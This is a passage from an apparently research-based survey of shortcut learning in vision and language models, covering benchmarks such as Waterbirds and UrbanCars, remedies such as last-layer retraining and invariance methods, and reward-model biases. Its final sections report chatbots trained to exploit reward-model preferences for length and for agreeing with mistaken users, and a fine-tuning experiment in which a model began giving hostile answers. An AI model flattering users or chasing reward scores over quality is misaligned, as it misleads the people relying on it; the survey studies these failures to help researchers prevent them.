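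These correlations reflect more than model size, since larger models are often newer and have better training data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 sets of models that differed only in size and compared every smaller model in a set with every larger one, which gave 26 pairs. On ImageNet, the larger model did better in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. It did worse on average on the other two datasets, by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars.

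The last figure makes large models look worse than they were. Size had no dependable effect on UrbanCars. The larger model scored higher in 12 pairs, lower in 13 and the same in one, and some of the differences exceeded 40 points. The published scores show that the average loss comes from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, where the larger model scored about 15 points lower on average across nine pairs. In the other 17 pairs, it scored about 1.5 points higher on average.

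The researchers also divided the UrbanCars pictures by whether the cues matched the car. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when both cues matched, but at only 0.16 when neither did. They suggest that larger models became better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the car. The amount of data correlated with accuracy about equally in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection of about two billion images, had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered collection of similar size, averaged 54.1%. In the study's strongest claim, Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap of about 25 points to curation.

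Other figures in the study make this doubtful. DFNDR-2B is filtered but also adds information from other trained models, and it comes from the team behind one family of models, MobileCLIP2. DFN-2B, which is filtered but lacks that added information, averaged 62.8%, almost the same as the 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B. The filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B come from the same source and tied at 62.0%, although the DataComp models were far better on ImageNet. Among CLIP models of the same design and size (ViT-B/16), the one trained on CommonCrawl scored 70.8% and the one trained on DataComp scored 61.2%. Some curated collections produced good models, but filtering alone did not reliably protect against two cues.

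The benefit of more data also seems to level off. Models trained on 13 million, 128 million and a billion unfiltered pictures from CommonPool averaged 21%, 41% and 62% on UrbanCars, but those trained on 12.8 billion averaged 61%. Models trained on the smallest collection got only 4% right on ImageNet, so they could hardly recognise anything. Part of the correlation between data and robustness may therefore arise because a model needs some basic ability to recognise images before it can use the right cue.

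The study also excluded proprietary models and models above 3.6 billion parameters. It tested the models without training them on the task, so it does not show what such training could fix. The results also depended on the wording of the descriptions, and a different set raised the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19.

Both teams tested four CLIP models that learned from LAION-2B and differ mainly in size, which allows a direct comparison of the two tests.

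| Model, from smallest to largest | Points lost on hard animal backgrounds (Wang and colleagues) | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (Sarridis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 16.0 | 72.8% |
| ViT-H | 12.6 | 48.8% |
| ViT-g | 13.5 | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG | 10.6 | 78.4% |

The largest model did best on both tests, but the second smallest did better than the smallest on one test and much worse on the other. The animal test uses real photographs and averages the score over all of them, while the car test uses artificial pictures and takes the score from the worst of eight groups. A single robustness test can therefore be misleading about whether a larger model is less prone to shortcuts.

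### A cue that people cannot see

Dataset collectors can look for unusual backgrounds if they know that backgrounds matter, but nobody looking at the pictures would notice the cues examined in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026). The study tested vision encoders, the parts of models that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other parts to use. A simple classifier could often identify from these numbers how a picture had been compressed, and even what make of camera had taken it.

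The researchers think encoders learn such traces because the traces correlate with what the pictures show. In one large web collection, for example, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To see whether the traces affected recognition, the team tested whether models could match a photograph to another of the same thing, taken with a different kind of camera, from a set of candidates. Success depended partly on which kind of camera had taken the wrong candidates.

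A larger collection of images did not remove the problem. The association between a picture's category and its JPEG compression settings was only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the standard version of ImageNet, and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 categories. Networks trained on the larger version carried more traces of the compression settings, and those traces interfered more with their answers. The training methods also differed slightly, so this comparison alone cannot show that the larger dataset caused the difference.

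The team then controlled the correlation directly by recompressing ImageNet's training pictures with 22 different settings and varying how often each category got its own setting. As the link between category and setting grew stronger, ResNet-50 became more sensitive to compression, and also to resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated. With strong links, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same artificial link, so an ordinary held-out test would have made the worse network look better.

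In a further experiment, the team drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures each from the web collection, with weak, ordinary and strong links between topic and camera settings. Models trained on the strongly linked set were the most easily distracted by the camera and the worst at recognising objects. Those trained on the weakly linked set recognised objects best. Since the sets were the same size, the difference came from which pictures they contained.

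Blurring pictures and changing their colours during training also made the networks less sensitive to the traces. The DINO models, which learn without labels or captions, relied on the traces less too, though they did not ignore them. Sensitivity to the traces does help some encoders tell photographs from AI-generated images.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Chat assistants that accept pictures combine a vision encoder with a large language model, so they have learned from far more text than CLIP did. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found in *SpurLens* that these assistants still rely on an object's usual surroundings to recognize it. Their method uses GPT-4 to list things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. Another program ranks photographs by how clearly they show each of these things. The researchers then ask a model whether it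 sees the object and compare its answers for the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs.

On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88% of objects when the things that usually appear with them were in the picture, and 68% when those things were missing. Seeing the usual accompanying things also made models report objects that were absent. GPT-4o-mini did this in 11% of pictures that showed them, compared with 1.4% of those that didn't. Telling models to ignore misleading surroundings helped little, and a simple classifier that used only a vision encoder's output showed a similar weakness.

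These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers tried many cues for each object and reported the one with the largest effect. An object away from its usual surroundings may also be harder to see for other reasons. An updated version of the study adds Qwen3.5, an open model from February 2026. Without the usual cue, it lost 10.5 points on COCO, compared with 15.2 for the older Qwen2-VL, and 13.8 points on ImageNet photographs, compared with 6.7. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models, but the newer model clearly still used context.

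Another kind of shortcut relies on general knowledge. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to Adidas's three-stripe logo. Five leading models of that time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers were the ones that would have been right for the unaltered versions.

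A simple classifier that read the output of vision encoders got the leg-counting task right 95% of the time, so information about the extra legs was available to the models. They did not use it for their answers, just as BERT did not use the information it had about the subjects and objects of sentences. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, apparently because the models then recognised the familiar subject less readily.

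A model can use the rule "dogs have four legs" as a shortcut instead of counting legs. Narrow data did not produce this shortcut, because the rule holds for almost every dog pictured on the internet, and a broader collection of ordinary photographs would confirm it. In two open model families, Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions gave the usual answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones.

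Their scores describe models from 2025, and later tests show more mixed results. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures and used them to test 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 92% on the ordinary pictures and 50% on the altered ones, while people scored 99% and 98%. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 97%, but scored only 48% on the altered ones. In about three quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count.

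The rise from 17% to 50% doesn't measure progress, because the new test uses different pictures and offers four answers to choose from. In most of the open model families, larger models did better, contrary to the earlier result, but the best open model reached only 65%. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main runs. Turning it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only about 4 points, and so did warning models that the pictures might be altered. Models missed removed parts much more often than added ones.

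The effect of size also depends on the question. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on altered pictures. When asked whether something was present, the 8-billion-parameter version was right 32% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version was right 74% of the time. On counting questions, they scored 15% and 13%. GPT-5, from 2025, also got just 15% of the counting questions right, but scored 85% on pictures of industrial objects. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much those models still count from memory.

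Language models can learn a similar shortcut from grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can associate a sentence pattern with a subject area and respond to the pattern instead of the meaning. If questions about places usually share one pattern, the model may answer "France" to a meaningless string of words that has the same pattern and contains "Paris". They demonstrated the effect by training open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on artificial data, and found signs of it in GPT-4o. The shortcut resembles the shared-words rule that McCoy and colleagues found in much smaller models, but relies on a different cue.

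### Which shortcuts have shrunk

Training on broader data has weakened shortcuts that have counterexamples in that data. Models now handle unfamiliar styles of picture much better, and some large ones choose shape over texture almost as often as people do. Models can also do well when there are two misleading cues, as in UrbanCars. Among the models that did well on all three tests in the study, the best on UrbanCars was a SigLIP model trained on Google's collection of ten billion pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was 86% on UrbanCars and 89% on CelebA, though it was far from the largest model tested.

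The mix of training data seems to be the best explanation for reduced reliance on shortcuts. It explained CLIP's robustness better than the number of pictures did, and changing it altered how much encoders relied on camera traces even when the number of pictures stayed the same. The small test with dogs and cats supports the same conclusion, since earlier training on ImageNet steered a network away from colour. More data helps a model that can barely recognise the intended feature, but once the model can recognise it, more data helps reliably only if it also weakens the misleading correlation. Larger models did better on the animal backgrounds but not consistently on UrbanCars, and the counting tests gave conflicting results on whether size helps.

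The shortcuts that persist are mostly those with few exceptions in ordinary data, such as that dogs have four legs, and those that collectors do not notice, such as camera traces. The view that shortcuts merely reflect narrow data and small models is therefore only partly right, because a collection of billions of pictures can still lack the examples that would distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut. Yudkowsky's training set, which has no molecular smiley faces, is an extreme case of this problem, and adding more ordinary smiles to it would not help.

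## Can the intended feature be recovered, and what extra information does it take?

A network that classifies birds by their background may never have learned to recognise birds, or it may have learned to but give the birds' own features too little weight when classifying. The second fault is much easier to repair, because a developer only has to change how the network combines its cues. In both cases, the developer needs information beyond the original labelled pictures to show which cue the trainers intended.

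### What a background-reliant network knows about birds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by placing birds from one photo collection onto landscapes from another. Its 4,795 training pictures show 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

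Because the pictures are composites, researchers can also show a network the same birds without the landscapes. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. The table gives the networks' worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

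| Training pictures with a matching background | Birds on landscapes | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background, and it did very badly on such pictures in the test. Yet it recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained on balanced pictures. It could recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its answers. The researchers also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

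They then reversed the task, making the background the intended feature and the bird the misleading cue. When bird and background always match, both tasks have the same training pictures and labels. A network trained this way had a worst-group accuracy of 93% on backgrounds without birds, but only 36% when the pictures included birds. As in Yudkowsky's reversed tank story, the pictures and labels did not determine which detector the trainers wanted, and the network had learned much of what it needed for both.

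### Retraining the last layer

In a ResNet-50, the layers before the last one turn a picture into 2,048 numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. They then discarded the last layer, froze the rest, and trained a new last layer on about 500 other pictures, with equal numbers from each of the four groups. The background does not predict the bird in those pictures, so using it does not help the new layer classify them.

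Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, calculated for the mix of groups in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is expected because the background usually matches the bird.

Much of what the network had learned about birds came from ImageNet. When the researchers started from random weights instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7% after ordinary training and only 54% with a new last layer. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 89% when only its new last layer was trained on Waterbirds. Pretraining mattered much less for recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where a network that started from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 40% after ordinary training and 85% with a new last layer. That dataset has about 163,000 training pictures, so a network can learn more from it.

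The team also trained networks from random weights on the pictures that Shah and colleagues had made by stacking a digit on top of a vehicle. When the digit always matched the vehicle, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle reliably. When the digit did not match in 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone. So a network can fail to learn the intended feature properly if a much simpler cue is always right, but a few exceptions may be enough for it to learn the feature, even if it still relies on the simpler cue.

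Retraining the last layer does not always remove a shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reproduces the gain on Waterbirds and reports another on skin images, where the misleading cue was a patch. Accuracy on malignant cases without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign cases without one fell significantly. The paper questions whether the retrained networks have stopped using every unwanted feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the method on texture bias, and found that retraining the last layer on repainted ImageNet pictures raised ResNet-50's shape preference from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% when the whole network was trained on such pictures.

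### Weighting the worst group

Another remedy changes what training tries to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues assigned every training picture to a group, such as "waterbird on land". During training, their procedure tracks the loss in each group and gives more weight to the groups where it is high. The aim is to find the network with the smallest value of

max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*)

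instead of the smallest average over all pictures. In the invented bird example with 90% shape reading, this method would prefer the shape rule, despite its lower average.

In practice, group weighting alone did not work well. Large networks can memorise their training pictures, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Once they do, the loss is close to zero in every group, so weighting the groups differently has almost no effect. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41% with or without group weighting.

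The method worked much better when the researchers also penalised large weights in the network heavily enough to prevent memorisation.

| Training with a strong penalty | Waterbirds, worst group | Blond hair, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising the average loss | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 84.6% | 86.7% |

A network that cannot memorise the exceptions must get some pictures wrong, and ordinary training concentrates those errors in the small groups. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the penalty.

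Group weighting needs a group label for every training picture, so somebody must identify the misleading cue and record it thousands of times. It also needs pictures that break the correlation. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that group weighting's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82% to 28% when the training data contained no birds on the wrong background.

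### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Developers may not know which cue is misleading, but they often know where their data came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed using this information. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass varies, while the animal's own features should indicate a cow equally well in both countries. Developers usually mix the photographs, which hides this difference.

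The method keeps each source separate and calls it an environment. It looks for features Φ and a final classifier *w* that solve this problem:

minimise the total loss of *w* applied to Φ, provided that *w* is the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment

A cue whose reliability varies between environments tends to violate the condition, because the best classifier would give it more weight in one environment than in another. Checking the condition exactly is difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty that grows as *w* moves away from the best classifier in any environment.

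Arjovsky and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with each digit coloured red or green. They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time. Colour predicted it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training produced a network that was right 87% of the time in training and 17% in the test. The new method scored 71% in training and 67% in the test, close to the 73% test score of a network given the digits without colour.

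In the bird example, shape has log-odds of 1.10 in both training environments, while colour has 1.39 in one and 2.20 in the other. The method uses this difference in stability. Giving more weight to one environment would not make shape the better predictor, because colour would still be right at least 80% of the time. Sagawa's groups avoid this problem by separating the pictures in which the cue is right from those in which it is wrong, but forming these groups requires knowing the cue.

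The approach was not a general solution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the invariance method, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks, each time holding back one environment for testing. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, the invariance method 66.0% and group weighting 65.5%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. On the camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues' study, all three scored between 47% and 48%.

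This does not contradict the group-weighting results on Waterbirds, because the groups here were whole environments instead of combinations of label and cue. The researchers suspect that using fairly large networks and varying the training pictures by cropping them and changing their colours helped ordinary training do so well.

On the coloured digits, the invariance method's advantage also depended on which data developers used to choose each method's settings, such as the size of a penalty. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings with held-back data from the training environments, the invariance method and ordinary training both scored 52%. When they used data from the test environment, the invariance method scored 70% and ordinary training 59%. Ignoring colour lowers accuracy in the training environments, so developers who judge only by those environments would tend to reject the settings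 that work. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reports variants of the task on which the practical version of the method fails.

### Information hidden in the settings

Some methods train without group labels. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a first network, treats its mistakes as likely exceptions to the shortcut, and gives them extra weight when training a second. Developers still usually choose its settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on a held-out set, which requires group labels for that set. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) reports that Just Train Twice reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when its settings were chosen this way, but 62.5% when they were chosen by average accuracy. Much of its advantage therefore depended on the group labels in the held-out set.

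Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison shows what each method needs:

| Method | Group labels it needs | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% |
| Just Train Twice | for a held-out set, to choose settings | 86.7% |
| Group weighting | for all training pictures and a held-out set | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | for a held-out set, to choose settings and train the last layer | 92.9% |

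These scores have hardly changed for networks of this kind. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (July 2026) reports 91.6% for group weighting and 92.3% for last-layer retraining. Researchers still compare methods by the group labels each one uses, as in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026).

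Newer methods need less information, however. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (March 2026) reports that editing a trained network with only ten cleaned pictures substantially reduced its reliance on the Waterbirds backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (May 2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% even when every training background matches the bird, with no labels for the missing groups. Its method prepares vision-language models to be insensitive to backgrounds, so the developers supplied the crucial information, that the background should be ignored, through the method's design.

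### HappyFaces

In 2022 the company Aligned AI turned the smile problem into a test for algorithms that are not given advance information about which cue to ignore. Its announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, introduces HappyFaces, a set of face photographs, each with a word written across it. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has the word "SAD". An algorithm trained on these pictures could classify new ones by the expression or by the word.

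A smiling face marked "SAD" belongs with the happy faces if the trainers wanted to recognise emotions, and with the sad ones if they wanted to read text. The benchmark therefore requires the algorithm to produce both classifiers. The algorithm can then show a person one picture on which they disagree and ask for the right label. The answer labels that picture and also tells the algorithm which task the trainers meant. Aligned AI calls this approach concept extrapolation.

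The algorithm receives the labelled pictures, plus unlabelled ones that include all four combinations of expression and word. Aligned AI tests the two classifiers on a set with equal numbers of each combination. An algorithm can score about 75% without separating the features. For example, two copies of a classifier that reads the word perfectly would get every question about the word right and half of those about the expression.

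The task becomes harder when few of the unlabelled pictures have a word that conflicts with the face. Aligned AI called the share of conflicting pictures the mix rate. In 2022 it reported that its own methods, then unpublished, had a best score of 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and a best average of 90.3% over mix rates from 0 to 30%.

The company compared its methods with DivDis, an algorithm Lee and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. DivDis trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads, each a separate classifier. Every head must fit the labelled pictures. On the unlabelled pictures, training penalises statistical dependence between the heads, so that one head's answer is little help in predicting another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could then reverse all of another's answers on those pictures while using the same feature.

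A person then labels a few of the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, but one was enough for the stacked digits and vehicles. A person could also choose a head without labelling anything new, by looking at heatmaps of which part of a picture each one uses.

On a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82%. A pair of networks trained separately reached 35%, which suggests that training the classifiers to differ was essential. But DivDis also had unlabelled pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds. On the standard celebrity dataset, its worst-group accuracy at recognising blond hair was only 55%, so a pair of classifiers trained to differ may not include the one people want.

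According to Aligned AI, DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50%, where the word and the expression are independent. At 10%, they agree in nine pictures out of ten. A perfect word classifier and a perfect expression classifier would then usually give the same answer, and DivDis would penalise them for it.

Readers of the announcement questioned how much HappyFaces proves. One asked how to stop people from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only the faces and the other only the words. Another replied that this would be cheating, because it would use human knowledge of what the features were. He also said that an algorithm prepared for every way of splitting a category might need more than two classifiers.

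This objection applies to the benchmark itself as well as to people who might cheat. Its designers chose two features, made sure the unlabelled pictures separated them, and told competitors to return two classifiers. With real photographs of smiles, nobody would know how many rival concepts to expect, and these could include teeth, raised cheeks, a posed photograph or a visible face. Aligned AI replied that it meant HappyFaces as a simplified model of a tool for monitoring AI systems in use, which would help engineers who know the subject when a system's features unexpectedly stop occurring together. That is a more modest aim than discovering what "smile" means from the pictures alone.

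### Shortcuts that nobody named in advance

Newer methods try to identify automatically which shortcuts to test for. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models to do this for text classifiers. One language model reads samples of the training text without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. The method then uses statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.

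UNMASK also checks whether the classifier uses each pattern. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the program measures how much the classifier's answer changes. UNMASK then uses the confirmed patterns to form groups, which replace the hand-made labels that last-layer retraining needs.

On MultiNLI, UNMASK found ten patterns, including the shared-words and negation cues that earlier researchers had found by hand. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. The best repair raised BERT's accuracy on the HANS test from about 52% to 65%. This repair changed how the whole model learned. A new last layer did not help BERT on this task, and Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the relevant grammatical patterns are too spread out for a last layer to reweight.

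Last-layer retraining did help on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women can mislead a classifier meant to detect toxic language. Retraining with UNMASK's patterns raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8%, from 59.0% after ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identities in the hand labels but missed "male" and "female".

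These results show that a program can find some shortcuts without users listing them first. But researchers already knew about the main shortcuts in both datasets, and the language model's training data may have described them. UNMASK finds only patterns that it can write as code, so it misses many differences in style or meaning.

One of its patterns on CivilComments was derogatory language, which a classifier for toxic comments should arguably rely on. Finding that a classifier relies on a pattern therefore does not settle whether the pattern is a shortcut. The instruction to look for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task leaves this judgement to the language model, which may get it wrong.

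Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for a shortcut in the changes that training makes to a model. Their method, GRASP, is for fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on a narrower task. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single pattern in the changes to each layer. It then discards that version and starts again, removing the part of every training step that would push the model along the same pattern. If *g* is the proposed change to a layer and *P* is the pattern, scaled to length one, GRASP uses

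*g* − (the amount of *P* in *g*) × *P*

The original model keeps whatever it already knew along that pattern, but fine-tuning cannot easily make it rely on the pattern more.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP by training a coding model to write insecure code. With ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile. GRASP reduced this to zero, while the share of insecure code on the intended task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In another test, they trained a small chat model on financial advice from Reddit, mostly from right-leaning posts. The chance of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 34% to 47% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 40% with GRASP.

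GRASP needs no label for the shortcut, but it relies on three assumptions. The shortcut must affect the model in much the same way in every example, the intended task must be varied, and the link between them must be harder for the pretrained model to predict than the task itself. The researchers chose datasets for which these assumptions were plausible. If the strongest pattern were part of the intended skill, GRASP would block that part of the skill instead of the shortcut. The researchers suggest that developers inspect the pattern and judge whether it is worth removing, so a person may still have to decide what the model was meant to learn.

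### How many answers would settle it

These experiments support the ambiguity claim, since the same Waterbirds pictures and labels can fit two sensible tasks. But they also show that resolving the ambiguity can take far less information than Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts might suggest.

His eleven unlabelled items can be sorted in 2,048 ways. A learner that treated every sorting as equally likely would need eleven yes-or-no answers to find the right one. If it has already narrowed the choice to the two columns in his table, one answer about a molecular smiley face is enough. Choosing among *k* equally likely rules takes at least log₂ *k* yes-or-no answers, so a learner with a thousand candidates might need only about ten well-chosen questions. Pretraining can partly narrow the choice beforehand.

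The difficult part is finding pictures whose labels would distinguish the intended feature from the shortcut. Last-layer retraining worked with 500 pictures because people had chosen them to break a correlation they knew about. DivDis can select which pictures people should label, but only from the unlabelled pictures it receives, and ordinary photographs contain no molecular smiley faces.

Aligned AI ultimately wanted to build an algorithm that could detect such a conflict from a single picture, or even from a picture of something it only predicts. Such a system might ask about molecular smiley faces before it could make any. People could then give the early input that Hibbard's case depends on. HappyFaces does not test this, because its algorithms are given the conflicting pictures and have no incentive to avoid asking about them.

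## Do shortcuts appear when models are trained to judge behaviour or pursue a goal?

Bill Hibbard wanted a machine that had learned to recognise human happiness to supply the rewards for a more intelligent one. Developers of language models now do something similar when they train a reward model on human judgements of a chatbot's answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot. A shortcut in the reward model leads to wrong scores, just as one in a photo classifier leads to wrong labels, but it also changes the chatbot's behaviour, because the chatbot learns to do whatever raises its score.

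### How a reward model works

The process starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate good answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the two stages that follow. In the first, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, though some developers leave this to another AI model or use website votes. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, *R*. Training treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of the choice:

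probability that people prefer A to B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

In the second stage, the language model answers more prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to do more of whatever earns reward, then adjusts the language model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

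reward used in training = *R* − λ × (distance from the original model)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody has to check the answers in this stage, so training can favour answers that the reward model rates highly but people would not choose.

### A preference for long answers

Language models tend to write longer answers after this training. Singhal and colleagues investigated why, using models with 7 billion parameters and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with upvotes used in place of direct choices. RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

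They grouped answers by length and compared rewards within each group before and after training to estimate how much of the rise in reward came from something other than length. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates show how often simulated raters preferred a trained model's answer to the original model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
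|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens (word pieces) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the rise in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The learned reward models did little or no better than a crude formula. The raters were OpenAI models, which may favour long answers, but this doesn't explain the whole result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers by the original WebGPT model, the answers were longer than those of the model trained on length, yet they won only 48% of comparisons. Training on length had therefore improved the answers in some other way too. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting kept the model from padding its answers with repetition and pushed it towards fuller descriptions.

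The recorded choices favoured longer answers only slightly, but the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Training had turned a weak tendency in the data into a strong one, as it did with the easily extracted cues that Hermann and colleagues studied. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Apart from length, it had apparently learned very little about what people prefer. Data augmentation, which adds artificial examples to the training set, halved the correlation without reducing accuracy.

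Length is partly a legitimate cue, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects content quality. Removing the link completely may therefore make the reward model worse, just as a classifier that ignores backgrounds loses some real evidence about blurred animals.

### Agreement with the user

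Reward models have improved a lot since 2023, partly because developers now try to remove the preference for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For each school maths problem, they compared a wrong answer with a short correct answer and with a wordy version of the same correct answer. The oldest model favoured wordiness. Several newer ones were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

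All five models were also biased against expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Their scores also depended on the order of the options and, weakly, on how closely the writing resembled that of particular language models.

The researchers then tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, and added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each reward model then favoured the suggested answer.

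| Reward model | When the user was wrong | When the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa sided with the user about as often whether the user was right or wrong. The other four sided with the user more often when the user was right. But when the user suggested a wrong answer, they still backed it in a quarter to more than half of cases, even though each had preferred the correct answer when the user made no suggestion.

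The two Skywork-Qwen models come from the same training process, and the larger one did better. But although AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B are the same size and started from the same family of language models, one backed wrong suggestions nearly twice as often as the other. Their later training must account for much of that difference.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal signals for wordy answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and treated the result as a direction representing wordiness. They then removed that direction from the signals for every new answer, much as GRASP removes a pattern from training steps.

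This worked well for length. When the reward models ranked 64 candidate answers to each maths problem, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of top-ranked answers that were correct rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method did not work for agreement. Any correction that made the reward models side less with mistaken users caused other problems, such as making them side less with users who were right. Users are often right, so agreement is useful evidence, and the reward models' internal signals did not separate useful agreement from harmful agreement.

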